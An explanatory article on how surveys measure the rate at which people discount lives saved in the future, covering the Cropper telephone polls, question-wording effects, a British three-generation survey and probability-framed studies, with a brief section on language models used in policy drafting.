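# Discounting future lives saved: survey evidence from people and the choices of language models

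## What it means to discount a life saved later

To discount a life saved later is to count it for less than a life saved now. The usual example is a choice between two public programmes that cost the same, when there is money for only one. One saves 100 lives now, and the other saves 200 lives in 25 years. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, put this choice to American households by telephone, with pollution as the cause of the deaths. A person who counts every life the same, whenever it is saved, picks the 200. A person who picks the 100 either gives the later lives less weight or doubts something in the description. Surveys since about 1990 have found that most of the public leans towards saving lives now.

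Real decisions often involve spending money now to save lives later. Cleaning up a toxic waste site or banning asbestos costs money at once, but the cancers it prevents would have appeared only decades later. Economists routinely discount future money. A 1992 article from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, gives the example of a dollar due in ten years. If money in the bank earns 5 per cent a year, that dollar is worth 61 cents today, because 61 cents would grow into a dollar by then. Lives can't be invested to earn interest, and regulators have long disagreed about whether to discount later lives in the same way.

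### The arithmetic

The horizon is the number of years until the later programme saves lives. The indifference point is the number of lives saved at that horizon that a chooser considers as good as one life saved now. The implied discount rate is the constant yearly rate that reduces the indifference point to one life over that horizon.

Suppose someone finds X lives now exactly as good as Y lives after T years. Each later life then has a weight of X/Y. If the weight shrinks at a constant yearly rate δ, it will have fallen to e^(−δT) after T years. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for δ gives

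δ = ln(Y/X) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a person who cannot decide between 100 lives now and 200 in 25 years, the indifference point is 2 and the implied rate is ln 2 / 25 = 0.693 / 25, or about 2.8 per cent a year.

The same two-for-one ratio gives very different rates at other horizons. At 5 years it implies 13.9 per cent a year, at 100 years only 0.7 per cent. Or hold the rate at 2.8 per cent and let the ratio move: the indifference point is then about 1.15 at 5 years, 2 at 25 years and 16 at 100. A ratio without its horizon therefore tells us very little about how heavily someone discounts. (The formula compounds continuously. Compounding once a year gives 14.9 per cent instead of 13.9 at the 5-year horizon and makes almost no difference at the longer ones.)

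A single answer only sets a bound on the discount rate. Choosing the 100 lives now implies a rate above 2.8 per cent, while choosing the 200 later implies a lower rate, which may be zero or even negative, as it is for someone who would rather save 90 people later than 100 today. Cropper and colleagues asked a second question to get closer to the indifference point, offering more later lives to respondents who had chosen the present and fewer to those who had chosen the future.

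The formula can also be applied to things other than lives, such as money. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of research on choices over time, applies it to an experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money later would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent respectively.

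### Constant rates and falling rates

If Thaler's subjects had discounted at one steady rate, the three figures would have agreed. Exponential discounting means applying the same yearly rate at every horizon, so that a benefit t years away has the weight

D(t) = 1 / (1 + ρ)^t

with ρ as the yearly rate. Hyperbolic discounting means discounting at a yearly rate that falls as the horizon lengthens. A common formula for it is

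D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where a larger α means steeper discounting. The table sets ρ at 2.8 per cent and α at 0.04, values at which both curves halve the weight of a life at 25 years and so agree on the 100-against-200 choice.

| Horizon | Exponential weight | Later lives as good as 100 now | Hyperbolic weight | Later lives as good as 100 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.87 | 115 | 0.83 | 120 |
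| 25 years | 0.50 | 200 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 100 years | 0.06 | 1,600 | 0.20 | 500 |

The hyperbolic chooser discounts the near future a little more and the distant future much less. The implied rate on that curve is 3.6 per cent at 5 years, 2.8 at 25 and 1.6 at 100. Cropper and colleagues fitted a different hyperbola, in which the yearly rate at time t is a constant divided by t, so a life loses the same share of its weight between years 50 and 100 as between years 1 and 2.

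The hyperbolic curve, unlike the exponential one, can also reverse a planner's choice between two programmes as their dates approach. If one programme saves 100 lives now and another saves 150 in 25 years, the first counts for more on both curves, since 150 later lives at half weight count as 75. If both programmes are delayed by 75 years, the earlier one still counts for more on the exponential curve, at 12.5 lives to about 9. On the hyperbolic curve the later one counts for more, at 30 lives to 25. A planner using the hyperbolic curve would therefore choose the later programme today, but would want to switch to the earlier one when the time came. Frederick and colleagues report this kind of reversal in experiments with money, in which the same person may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

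A rate that falls with the horizon doesn't quite prove that the discount curve is hyperbolic, though. Frederick and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Read, who measured discounting over two years and then separately over each of the three eight-month periods within them. The rates for the three periods were roughly equal, but together they added up to more discounting than he found for the two years as a whole. People may discount more per year over shorter periods, which would also produce lower annual rates at long horizons. Frederick and colleagues leave the question open because Read's result is hard to reconcile with the preference reversals.

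### Reasons for choosing the present

An implied discount rate describes a choice but not the reason for it. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and reserve "time preference" for preferring to have the benefit itself sooner. The narrower idea, pure time preference, matters most in ethics. It means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, with certainty, wealth and everything else held equal.

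Uncertainty can lead someone to the same choice without any pure time preference. If I give the later programme an even chance of working, I expect it to save 100 lives, no more than the present programme. A failure risk of a little under 3 per cent a year over 25 years gives that even chance. Someone who sees such a risk and counts all lives equally has the same implied rate as someone who trusts the programme completely and discounts future people at 2.8 per cent, so we cannot tell them apart from this one choice.

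Expecting better medicine has a similar effect. If doctors 25 years from now could save half of the 200 anyway, the later programme would save only 100 more. Some of the people Cropper and colleagues interviewed gave technical progress as their reason for always choosing the present. The researchers concede that these people may not have been answering the intended question, which was about lives and not about how cheaply they could be saved. They add that such respondents may instead think later generations should look after themselves, which would be a view about responsibility and not impatience either.

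Rising wealth is a stronger reason to discount future money than future lives. An extra hundred dollars does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, so a planner who expects our descendants to be richer can give their dollars less weight while caring about their welfare just as much. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting an outcome because it will do less good from discounting the good itself. It is hard to see why death would be a smaller loss to the person who dies because the people around them had become richer.

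Closeness is another possible reason to discount later lives. People care more about their families, friends and perhaps compatriots than about strangers, and these ties weaken over the generations. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive delta* (delta is the rate of pure time preference) points to a limit on this argument. We have such ties to only some of the people alive at any time, and a stranger does not matter less to us for living later. The survey question concerns anonymous victims of pollution. Closeness gives a respondent a reason to prefer the present programme only if they picture someone close to them, such as a daughter, among the 100.

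One answer can reflect all of these motives, and the wording of a question can reveal some and hide others, as Frederick (2003) found with uncertainty.

### Whose lives, and what kind of delay

The 100 lives that the present programme would save are statistical lives. A statistical life is one expected death prevented among many people who each face a small risk. If a programme removes a 1-in-10,000 risk of death from each of a million people, it saves 100 statistical lives, although no one will ever learn which 100 people they are. Economists can also use the idea to value safety in money without asking anyone to put a price on their own life. If each of those million people would pay $500 to remove the risk, together they would pay $500 million to prevent 100 deaths, or $5 million per statistical life. These figures are illustrative, but the method is standard.

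*Discounting and the Evaluation of Lifesaving Programs* (Cropper and Portney, 1990) treats two kinds of delay as separate problems. One is latency, the delay between exposure to a hazard and the illness or death it causes in the same person. For example, a worker who breathes asbestos fibres can die of the resulting cancer in retirement, perhaps 20 to 40 years later. The other is delay across generations. Nuclear waste can stay dangerous for thousands of years, so storing it more safely would protect people who are not yet born.

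Analysts have often overlooked that latency also reduces the number of years of life saved. Someone who breathes asbestos at 40 and would fall ill at 60 has the twenty years in between either way, so removing the asbestos saves fewer years of life than preventing a fatal accident at 40. Cropper and Portney cite a calculation for a white man, with interest and time preference both at 5 per cent a year. For a small cut in his current risk of death, he would pay 70 per cent as much at 60 as he would at 40. Discounting the age-60 sum over twenty years reduces it to 26 per cent of the age-40 sum. The latent benefit is therefore worth 74 percentage points less than the immediate one, 30 because fewer years of life are at stake and 44 because of discounting. An analyst who counts only deaths will not separate these two effects.

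The case for discounting depends partly on whose preference it reflects. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of a basketball fan who badly wants the Knicks to win a title in 2022 and would not find a title in 2030 nearly good enough. The wish may be irrational, but it is the fan's own, and a theory that gives weight to what people want for themselves has to count it somehow. With latency, the person who would rather have the benefit early is also the one who would have to wait, whereas between generations, the people choosing prefer the present and others are worse off for it.

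The two kinds of delay are harder to separate in practice because generations overlap. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) works through an example with a pure time preference of 3 per cent a year and 25 years between generations. A planner using those figures values the lifetime welfare of people aged 50 or more about twice as highly as that of their children, and four times as highly as that of their grandchildren. Many of these children and grandchildren are alive now, so discounting the future also gives some living people less weight than others.

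The 100-against-200 question is ambiguous about the kind of delay involved, because it states when the 200 people would die but not how old they would be. In 25 years, they could be people who are middle-aged today, people who are children today, or young adults who have not yet been born. Nearly all of them would already be alive today if the horizon were 5 years, but hardly any would be if it were 100 years. A longer horizon therefore changes who the people are as well as how long the wait is, which may explain some of the fall in the implied rate.

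### Why the question is put to language models

People have begun to use language models for such decisions. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini, and in November 2026 Transformer, in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, described a city manager in Georgia who had used ChatGPT to write laws and policies for some 20,000 residents. In such work, a model can give future people a lower weight without mentioning a discount rate. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average the models gave pensions about 15 per cent, against 40 to 45 per cent in the reference budgets, though the instructions didn't ask for a cut. The experiment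 did not vary delay or count lives, so it shows only that a model's spending choices can imply weights that nobody specified. A weight on future lives might come from past writing. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, observes that how people have written about a policy problem may well shape a model's output on it, and the writing on this problem includes work by officials who discounted later lives and by officials who refused to.

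## How surveys measured the rate at which people discount future lives

Economists can infer how people discount money from what they buy. A household that won't pay extra for an efficient air conditioner, for example, gives up later savings on electricity. People don't make comparable purchases to save strangers' lives 25 years from now, so researchers have to use surveys to measure the discount rate for lives.

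Horowitz and Carson (1990), in *Discounting Statistical Lives*, measured the rate at which people discount future lives by asking them to choose between a public project that saves lives now and one that saves lives later. As Carson and Roth Tran (2009) explain in *Discounting Behavior and Environmental Decisions*, the present project always saves the same number of statistical lives, while the number saved by the later project varies randomly across respondents. The share of respondents who choose the present project at each number shows how discount rates are distributed across the population. In the main example, the median rate was close to the market rate of interest, and Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2006), in *Willingness to pay for mortality risk reductions*, put it at 4.5 per cent a year. A substantial part of the sample had quite low rates, and there was some evidence that rates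 differ between types of risk.

### Three telephone polls

Cropper and colleagues used this design in three polls. The first, in November and December 1990, covered about 1,000 households in Maryland. Half heard about a later programme 25 years away, and half about one 100 years away. In the second, in March and April 1991, 564 households in and around Washington answered the question with a horizon of 50 years. The third covered a national sample of 1,000 households in the autumn of 1991, with horizons of 5 and 10 years. Of the more than 3,000 households that took part in the polls, about 2,600 answered the question about timing. The rest, all in the Washington poll, answered a different question about the ages of the people saved.

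Each question was a forced choice between programme A and programme B. In the Maryland and national polls, the second question changed the number of lives saved later. In the Washington poll, it kept the numbers the same and changed the date. People who had chosen the present heard that the later programme would take 25 years instead of 50, and people who had chosen the future heard that it would take 100.

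The telephone question mentioned pollution but deliberately did not describe how either programme would work. In earlier written trials, the researchers had described real programmes, such as burning or burying hazardous waste, and found that increasing the number of lives saved later did not lead more people to choose the later programme. Many respondents based their choice on a dislike of incineration. The telephone question also asked people to choose on the government's behalf, not their own.

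### From two answers to a discount rate

Let z be the weight that a respondent gives to one later life. Programme A saves X lives now. Programme B saves Y lives later, which this person counts as zY. They choose A if X is larger than zY, or in other words if

z < X/Y

With 100 lives now against 200 later, X/Y is 0.5, so choosing A means that z is below 0.5.

Each answer shows only whether a person's z is above or below a threshold, but many answers together show how z varies across the population. In the Maryland poll, according to the 1992 article from Resources for the Future, 68 per cent chose 100 lives now over 200 in 25 years, which means their z was below 0.5. The share choosing 100 lives now was 51 per cent when the later programme saved 500 lives, and 38 per cent when it saved 4,000. It passes through 50 per cent at about 600 later lives, so the median respondent valued 100 lives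 now about as much as 600 lives in 25 years.

The second question narrows the range of possible discount rates for each person. Suppose the first choice is between saving 100 lives now (A) and 200 lives in 25 years (B), and the second question changes the 200 to 400 for people who chose A and to 150 for people who chose B (the 400 and 150 are illustrative). This gives four possible pairs of answers.

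| First answer, second answer | Weight z on a later life | Implied discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A again at 400 | below 0.25 | above 5.5% |
| A, then B at 400 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 2.8% to 5.5% |
| B, then A at 150 | 0.5 to 0.67 | 1.6% to 2.8% |
| B, then B again at 150 | above 0.67 | below 1.6%, possibly negative |

The Washington follow-up can similarly narrow the range, but only if the respondent discounts at the same rate over both horizons. Testing whether people do this was one of the researchers' aims.

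Cropper and colleagues estimated the spread of z in two ways. One used the raw shares and assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution. The other assumed that z is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The share choosing A is then

Φ[(ln(X/Y) − μ) / σ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and the standard deviation of ln z. Since z equals e^(−δT), ln z is just −δT. Assuming a lognormal z therefore amounts to assuming that the discount rates themselves follow a bell curve, with a mean of −μ/T. The researchers chose the values of μ and σ that made the answers they had actually received most probable. In the example above, a person who answers A and then B contributes the probability that z lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

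At every horizon, the share of people choosing the present programme rose as the later programme saved fewer lives. The design did not force this pattern, since different groups heard different ratios, so it suggests that people paid attention to the numbers. At a given ratio, more people also chose the present programme when the later one was further in the future.

### The medians

The table gives the median rates, which rest on 2,387 usable responses, and the means of the fitted bell curves.

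| Horizon | Poll | Later lives as good as one now | Median implied rate | Mean of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | National | 2.3 | 16.8% | 27.4% |
| 10 years | National | 3 | 11.2% | 17.9% |
| 25 years | Maryland | 6 | 7.4% | 8.6% |
| 50 years | Washington | 11 | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| 100 years | Maryland | 44 or 45 | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The article's text gives the discount rate over 100 years as 3.4 per cent in one place and 3.7 in another. The 3.8 above comes from its table of medians and is consistent with an indifference point of 44 or 45, while 3.4 is the mean of the fitted curve. The mean and median of a bell curve are equal, so the wide gap between them at 5 years suggests that the rates for that period were not distributed that way. A minority of respondents with extremely high rates probably pulled the mean up.

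Most of the discounting happens in the first five years. At the median, a life saved five years from now counts for 43 per cent of a life saved now. A life saved ten years from now counts for 33 per cent, so the decline over the second five years is less than 6 per cent a year. Indifference to the unborn can't explain such a steep decline within the first five years.

Differences between people also cannot explain why the median discount rate falls as the horizon lengthens. Carson and Roth Tran point out that a population's overall rate can fall even if each person discounts at a constant rate. At long horizons, people with high rates give later lives almost no weight, so the average weight comes mainly from people with low rates. But the median rate would not change if everyone had a constant rate, because the person in the middle at 25 years would also be in the middle at 100. In the Maryland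 poll, the median was 7.4 per cent among the half asked about 25 years and 3.8 per cent among the half asked about 100.

Cropper and colleagues described the fall in the yearly discount rate with two kinds of curve. The first was a straight line, with the rate dropping by the same amount each year. Fitted to the answers for 5 and 10 years, the line starts at 34 per cent and reaches zero in under 12 years. Fitted to the answers for 25 and 100 years, it starts at 8.7 per cent and takes 122 years to reach zero, so no single line fits both pairs. The second was the hyperbola described earlier, a constant divided by t. The constant averaged 0.80, which makes the rate 80 per cent in year 1, 8 per cent in year 10 and 0.8 per cent in year 100. (The article prints 0.08 for year 100, apparently in error.) This curve has no finite value at time zero, so the discounting has to start from year 1, and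 one life now then counts as much as T^0.80 lives in year T.

Working out the indifference points from the fitted curves shows how well they do.

| Horizon | Median in the polls | Straight lines | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 years | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 50 years | 11 | 31 | 23 |
| 100 years | 44 or 45 | 164 | 39 |

The lines fit better at 25 years and the hyperbola fits better at 50 and 100, while both overshoot at 5 and 10. The 50-year row is the most informative because the researchers left the Washington answers out when fitting either curve. Both curves predict at least twice as many lives as the Washington median. There is good evidence that the discount rate falls, but the polls do not establish which formula it follows.

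### People who would not trade

The medians don't show how widely people disagreed. At 100 years, 47 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 later, implying a rate above 4.2 per cent. At 25 years, 38 per cent preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 4,000 later, implying a rate above 14.8 per cent. (An earlier paper by the same team gives 3,000 as the highest number at that horizon.) At 5 years, 18 per cent of people had rates above 72 per cent. But about 10 per cent at each horizon chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives. Many of them spoke of a responsibility to future generations, although Cropper and colleagues could not rule out that some thought the government was already doing too little for them.

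Some respondents who chose the present seem to have been unwilling to trade lives saved now for any number saved later. In the Washington poll, the share preferring the present stayed at about 44 per cent whether the later programme saved 1,000 lives or 15,000, according to the Resources for the Future team's first paper on the Maryland and Washington polls, from 1991. No finite discount rate describes someone who would choose the present against any number of later lives, because even a steep rate implies a number at which the person would be indifferent. In the national survey, interviewers asked people who had chosen the present whether any number of later lives would change their minds. Among all respondents with the 10-year horizon, 12 per cent said that none would, and the share was smaller at 5 years.

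This makes the median at 100 years sensitive to small changes in the responses. Half the respondents preferred saving 100 lives now to saving roughly 4,450 in a century, and 47 per cent still did when the later number was 7,000. If another 3 in every 100 people had preferred the present at 7,000, the indifference point would have been at least 70 future lives per life today, instead of 44 or 45. The estimate of 45 therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that nearly half the sample preferred to save lives now at every number offered.

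Of the Maryland respondents who had chosen the present both times, 47 per cent picked the explanation that future lives "will be saved some other way". The researchers argued that it made little sense to calculate a rate of exchange for people who saw no need for an exchange, so the 1991 paper also gave results without them. This lowered the mean discount rate from 8.6 to 6.5 per cent at 25 years, and from 3.4 to 2.7 per cent at 100 years. The remaining respondents still discounted later lives heavily, and at a lower rate over the longer period.

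### The reasons people gave

In the later two polls, people who had always chosen the same side explained why in their own words. Among those who always chose the present in the Washington poll, 31 per cent said technical progress would save people in the future, 32 per cent said one should live day by day, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. In the national survey, which had shorter horizons, 23 per cent cited technical progress, 21 per cent living day by day and 11 per cent uncertainty, while another 10 per cent wanted to solve the problem now. Only about 7 per cent in either poll said the life saved might be their own or a relative's.

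Nearly half of the Washington explanations and a third of the national ones cited technical progress or uncertainty, neither of which is pure time preference. Carson and Roth Tran note that people who doubt a survey's premise in such ways can appear to have an infinite discount rate. The explanation that one lives day by day is closer to pure time preference, though it may be more of a motto than a considered view about when lives matter. Among those who always chose the future, the most common reason was to make the future better, given by half of them in Washington and a third in the national survey.

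The evidence on self-interest is mixed. In the national survey, 40 per cent of respondents said that they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but they were no more likely than other respondents to choose the present-day programme. But over horizons of 25 years or more, each extra decade of a respondent's age added about 0.7 percentage points to the yearly discount rate, as one would expect if older people thought they were less likely to benefit from the later programme. Having children under 18 at home added about 1.5 points at these horizons and had no clear effect at 5 or 10 years. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children, as most would be in 5 years but not in 25.

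Black respondents discounted future lives at higher rates than other respondents, even after the researchers allowed for income and education. The researchers thought cultural factors or shorter life expectancy might explain this. Income and education made no difference to the rates, although poorer people usually discount money more heavily than richer people.

Respondents also cared about the age of the people saved. In the national survey, the median respondent thought that saving one person aged 20 or 40 was about as good as saving seven people aged 60. The pollution question didn't specify the victims' ages, so anyone who pictured the later victims as older had a reason unrelated to time to discount them.

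### Lives and money

The national survey also asked people to imagine winning a lottery and to choose between $10,000 now and a larger sum in 5 or 10 years. The larger sum started at $30,000, and a second question adjusted it, as in the questions about lives. The implied discount rate for money was about 20 per cent a year over 5 years, close to the 16.8 per cent for lives. Over 10 years it was about 10 per cent, compared with 11.2 per cent for lives. The rates for money were well above what a bank would have paid, but economists had found similar rates in purchases of air conditioners and in how Navy personnel valued re-enlistment bonuses.

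People who always took the $10,000 also had significantly higher discount rates for lives than people who were willing to wait. Answers about lives varied more than answers about money. When the researchers fitted straight lines to both sets of answers, the standard deviation of the starting rate was about twice as large for lives as for money.

The order of the questions mattered somewhat. The starting rate for lives was 37 per cent among the half of the sample who heard the money questions first, and 30 per cent among those who began with lives. The starting rate for money in the whole sample was also 30 per cent, so the match between the two rates does not seem to depend on having money in mind first. It may still reflect something about answering in a telephone interview of only 12 to 15 minutes, such as a general preference for immediate outcomes.

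The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, had argued for years that agencies should discount lives at the same rate as costs. Cropper and colleagues saw their survey results as support for this policy. They thought the economic argument for it was sound, and they found it "comforting" that the public appeared to agree.

The answers don't fully support that conclusion. The researchers compared lives with money only at horizons of 5 and 10 years, whereas the disputes over asbestos and toxic waste concerned cancers decades away. A government that followed the medians would have to use a different rate for each horizon, but the Office wanted to use the rate for costs. Many of those who always chose to save lives in the present also expected someone else to save the later victims, so their choices are weak evidence that they would count those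 victims less.

### Similar surveys elsewhere

As in these American polls, discount rates in an Italian survey were lower for longer horizons. Alberini, Tonin and Turvani (2009), in *Rates of Time Preferences for Saving Lives in the Hazardous Waste Site*, asked Italians to choose between saving 100 lives now and varying numbers later. They estimated a rate of 12 per cent a year when they assumed it was constant and the same for everybody. When they let the rate depend on the horizon, it was 16 per cent at 10 years and under 4 per cent at 40 years or more. Unlike Cropper and colleagues, they found little sign that the rate varied with respondents' personal characteristics.

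The discount rate seems to depend more on where people live. Poulos and Whittington (2000), in *Time preferences for life-saving programs*, surveyed people in six poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe. The rates differed significantly between these countries and were much higher than those from the United States and Western Europe. A constant rate did not fit these answers either.

People's willingness to pay for their own later safety implies lower rates. In the 2006 study that quotes the Horowitz and Carson figure, Alberini, Cropper and two co-authors asked Canadians and Americans aged 40 to 60 what they would pay today to reduce their risk of dying after they turned 70. After allowing for the chance of not living that long, the answers implied rates of 3.0 to 8.6 per cent in Canada and 1.3 to 5.6 per cent in the United States. The delays ran from 10 to 30 years. For strangers'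 lives, the median rates were 11.2 per cent at 10 years and 7.4 per cent at 25. This difference does not establish that people are more patient about themselves than about others, because respondents state a sum of money in one kind of survey and choose between two groups of people in the other, and the surveys differ in most other ways too. The form of the question also matters a great deal when it concerns only strangers' lives, as Frederick (2003) found in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* when he put several versions to 401 respondents.

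## How the answers change with the question

Frederick's 2003 survey tested whether the telephone polls had measured a settled attitude or a reaction to one particular question. He surveyed 401 registered voters and students, comparing seven procedures for asking about the same subject. The discount rates varied widely between procedures, and many of the procedures showed no preference for the present generation.

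One version of the question offered two programmes that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The second would save 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) reports that 80 per cent chose the equal split. Anyone who discounts later lives at all should choose the first programme, because it saves the same number sooner. Yet in the Maryland poll, about two-thirds had preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 200 in 25 years.

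Frederick also found lower discount rates when respondents supplied a number than when they chose between two programmes. He did not test whether the order of the questions mattered, so earlier questions may have influenced the later answers of people who answered more than one version. This makes the exact size of the differences uncertain, but it probably doesn't explain why the preference for the present disappeared in so many versions.

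### What a wording brings in and shuts out

The Maryland question, as Resources for the Future printed it, began with a forecast that without programmes to control the pollution, 100 people would die this year and 200 would die T years from now. Under this forecast, choosing the present programme leaves 200 people to die, and choosing the later one leaves 100. But the forecast didn't rule out another programme, started in ten or twenty years, that would save the 200, whereas the 100 could only be saved now. A respondent could therefore choose the present programme in the hope of saving all 300. Many probably did, since nearly half of the Maryland respondents who always chose the present programme said the future lives would be saved some other way.

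Frederick's 300-life question is less likely to make respondents think that doctors will save the grandchildren anyway, because it gives no dates and mentions no continuing hazard. It does raise the issue of fairness, because one programme saves nobody in two of the generations. Respondents can choose the fairer programme without saving fewer lives, as both save 300. The question also describes later victims as members of "your children's generation" rather than anonymous people in a distant year, so closeness, which usually favours the present, gives respondents a reason to consider the future.

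Frederick's 2006 framework treats hope for a later rescue as a reason to expect the later programme to do less good, rather than as a way of giving that good less weight. It also separates discounting one's own future welfare from discounting that of other people who will be alive later. The telephone question mixes the two at short horizons, since a respondent might be among the people saved on either date. Long horizons do not fully solve this. Graham and colleagues cite the psychologist Gretchen Chapman's point that the next 100 years include both the rest of the respondent's own life and the lives of people who come after.

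Fairness fits neither distinction. For people who want every generation to get a share, the value of saving one more person depends on how many others in that generation the programme has already saved. Because they attach no fixed weight to a later life, their answers cannot be turned into a yearly rate. The next survey suggests that many people think this way.

### Three generations in Britain

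Graham and colleagues built on the 300-life question in a survey of nearly 10,000 British adults between 2013 and 2015. Interviewers from the national statistics office visited a random sample of households and showed each respondent a card with three health policies. The policies would all start the next year, run for 30 years and cost the same, but the government could afford only one. The researchers ran two versions, which differed only in policy C.

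| Policy | Own generation | Children's | Grandchildren's | Chose it, version 1 | Chose it, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 million | 2 million | 1 million | 13% | 23% |
| B | none | 3 million | 3 million | 26% | 22% |
| C in version 1 | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 54% | |
| C in version 2 | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million | | 51% |

The remaining 8 and 5 per cent had no preference. So at most about one person in four chose the policy that did most for their own generation.

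Every policy on the card saves 6 million lives. Someone who discounts later lives at any positive constant rate should therefore choose A, while someone with a negative rate, who gives later lives more weight, should choose B. At a rate of zero, all three are equally good. No constant rate makes C better than both A and B, yet more than half of the respondents chose it in each version. The simplest explanation is that many people count all lives about equally and then look for a policy that leaves nobody out.

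The researchers had worried that the equal split in version 1 was attracting people who gave little thought to how much the different generations mattered to them, so they replaced it. Support for policy A then rose by ten percentage points, which suggests that some people who like an equal split lean towards their own generation when they can't have one. But policy C kept nearly all its support, even though it now gave the grandchildren three times as much as the respondents' own generation.

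They also wondered whether mentioning children's and grandchildren's lives was swaying people, so in later months they asked about protection against disastrous floods, with 300, 200 and 100 fewer floods in place of the millions of lives saved. The share choosing policy A rose to 29 per cent in version 1 and 32 per cent in version 2, while the share choosing C fell to 40 per cent in both. People may be more willing to favour themselves when buildings are at stake. Another possible explanation is the timing, since the flood questions began in February 2014, during a winter of exceptional rain and flooding in Britain.

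The British survey and the American polls found opposite associations between parenthood and discounting. In the British survey, the odds of choosing policy A on the questions about lives were 1.4 to 1.5 times as high among people who had never had responsibility for a child as among those who had raised children in the past. In the American polls, Cropper and colleagues found heavier discounting among people with children at home. The British card referred to "your children's generation", while the American question described unnamed victims in a distant year, so a parent could more easily think of a son or daughter when answering the British question.

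These answers are about generations and do not specify a number of years into the future. The grandchildren of a 75-year-old, for example, may already be adults. The survey therefore contradicts the idea that most people put their own generation first, but it does not measure how many lives in 2050 they would accept in exchange for one today.

How the options were presented to the British respondents may matter as much as the mention of children. The respondents saw a sequence of benefits, one for each generation. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, point out that the evidence for discounting future lives comes from comparisons between now and a single later date. A generation that gets nothing is conspicuous on a card showing three generations, but in a choice between two dates, one group gets nothing whichever programme is chosen.

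Even so, people asked about several generations together do not always divide things evenly among them. Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which people divided resources among the current generation and successive later ones. They gave most to the current generation and rapidly less to each later one. These participants divided resources rather than saving lives, and they set the shares themselves instead of picking one of three packages. Either difference could explain why the results differ from Britain's.

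### Stating the odds

People prefer immediate rewards partly because those rewards are certain. In an experiment with money, Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group 100 Dutch florins now or 110 in a month, and 82 per cent took the 100. They offered another group a 50 per cent chance of each sum, with the same delay, and only 39 per cent chose the earlier one.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, applied the same idea to lives by stating the odds in the question. In one of their studies, 489 Americans chose between saving one person now with 50 per cent certainty and saving one person in 100 years with a certainty that ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The certainty at which someone switches to the later person shows how much less that person counts. On average, people switched at 58.4 per cent. If a 50 per cent chance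 of saving someone is worth half a life, then 0.5 lives now were as good as 0.584 lives in a century. The indifference point is 0.584/0.5, or about 1.17, and the implied discount rate is

ln(1.17) / 100 ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent a year.

The Maryland median for the same horizon was more than twenty times as high.

The implied discount rate rose about fifteenfold when the researchers repeated the study with a new sample of 499 people and ten later lives instead of one. If each later life had still counted for 1/1.17 of a present one, people should have chosen the ten once the chance of saving them reached about 6 per cent. On average, they switched at 51.8 per cent. They therefore valued an expected half a life now as much as an expected 5.18 lives later, which gives an indifference point of 10.4 and an implied rate of 2.3 per cent a year. This result makes it harder to attribute most of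 the discounting in the telephone polls to doubt about the future.

People barely reacted to the nine extra lives. Both averages are close to the 50 per cent chance that the researchers set for saving the present life, perhaps because many respondents compared the two percentages and paid little attention to the number of people. An average of about 52 per cent could also come from combining one group that switched almost at once with another that switched only when success was nearly certain, in which case the implied discount rate would describe neither group.

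The figures changed again when the question was reversed, with the certainty of saving the later life fixed at 50 per cent and the certainty of saving the present one varied. Respondents treated saving one life in 100 years at 50 per cent certainty as equal to saving one now at 36.5 per cent. That implies a discount rate of 0.31 per cent a year, twice the rate from the original question. With ten later lives, the equivalent certainty for one life now was 42.7 per cent, which implies a rate of about 2.5 per cent a year.

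These averages also leave out many people, because the researchers calculated them only for respondents with a clear switching point at every horizon from 100 to 100,000 years. In the original direction, 154 of the 489 people in the one-for-one study and 203 of the 499 in the ten-for-one study met that condition. Someone who would save the present person whatever the odds has no switching point to average. On the curve that the researchers fitted to all 489 people's choices, the typical switching point at 100 years is closer to 76 per cent, which implies a rate of about 0.4 per cent. That is still low, but more than double the rate for the smaller group.

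In another of their studies, 246people chose between saving one person now for certain and saving ten people later with varying certainty. According to the fitted curves, the typical participant would choose to save the ten in 100 years only if the chance of success was at least about 82 per cent. If the ten would be saved in 1,000 years, the typical participant would save the one person now even if saving the ten was certain. This strong preference for the present requires only a discount rate above 0.23 per cent a year, because even very small rates compound to a large discount over a thousand years.

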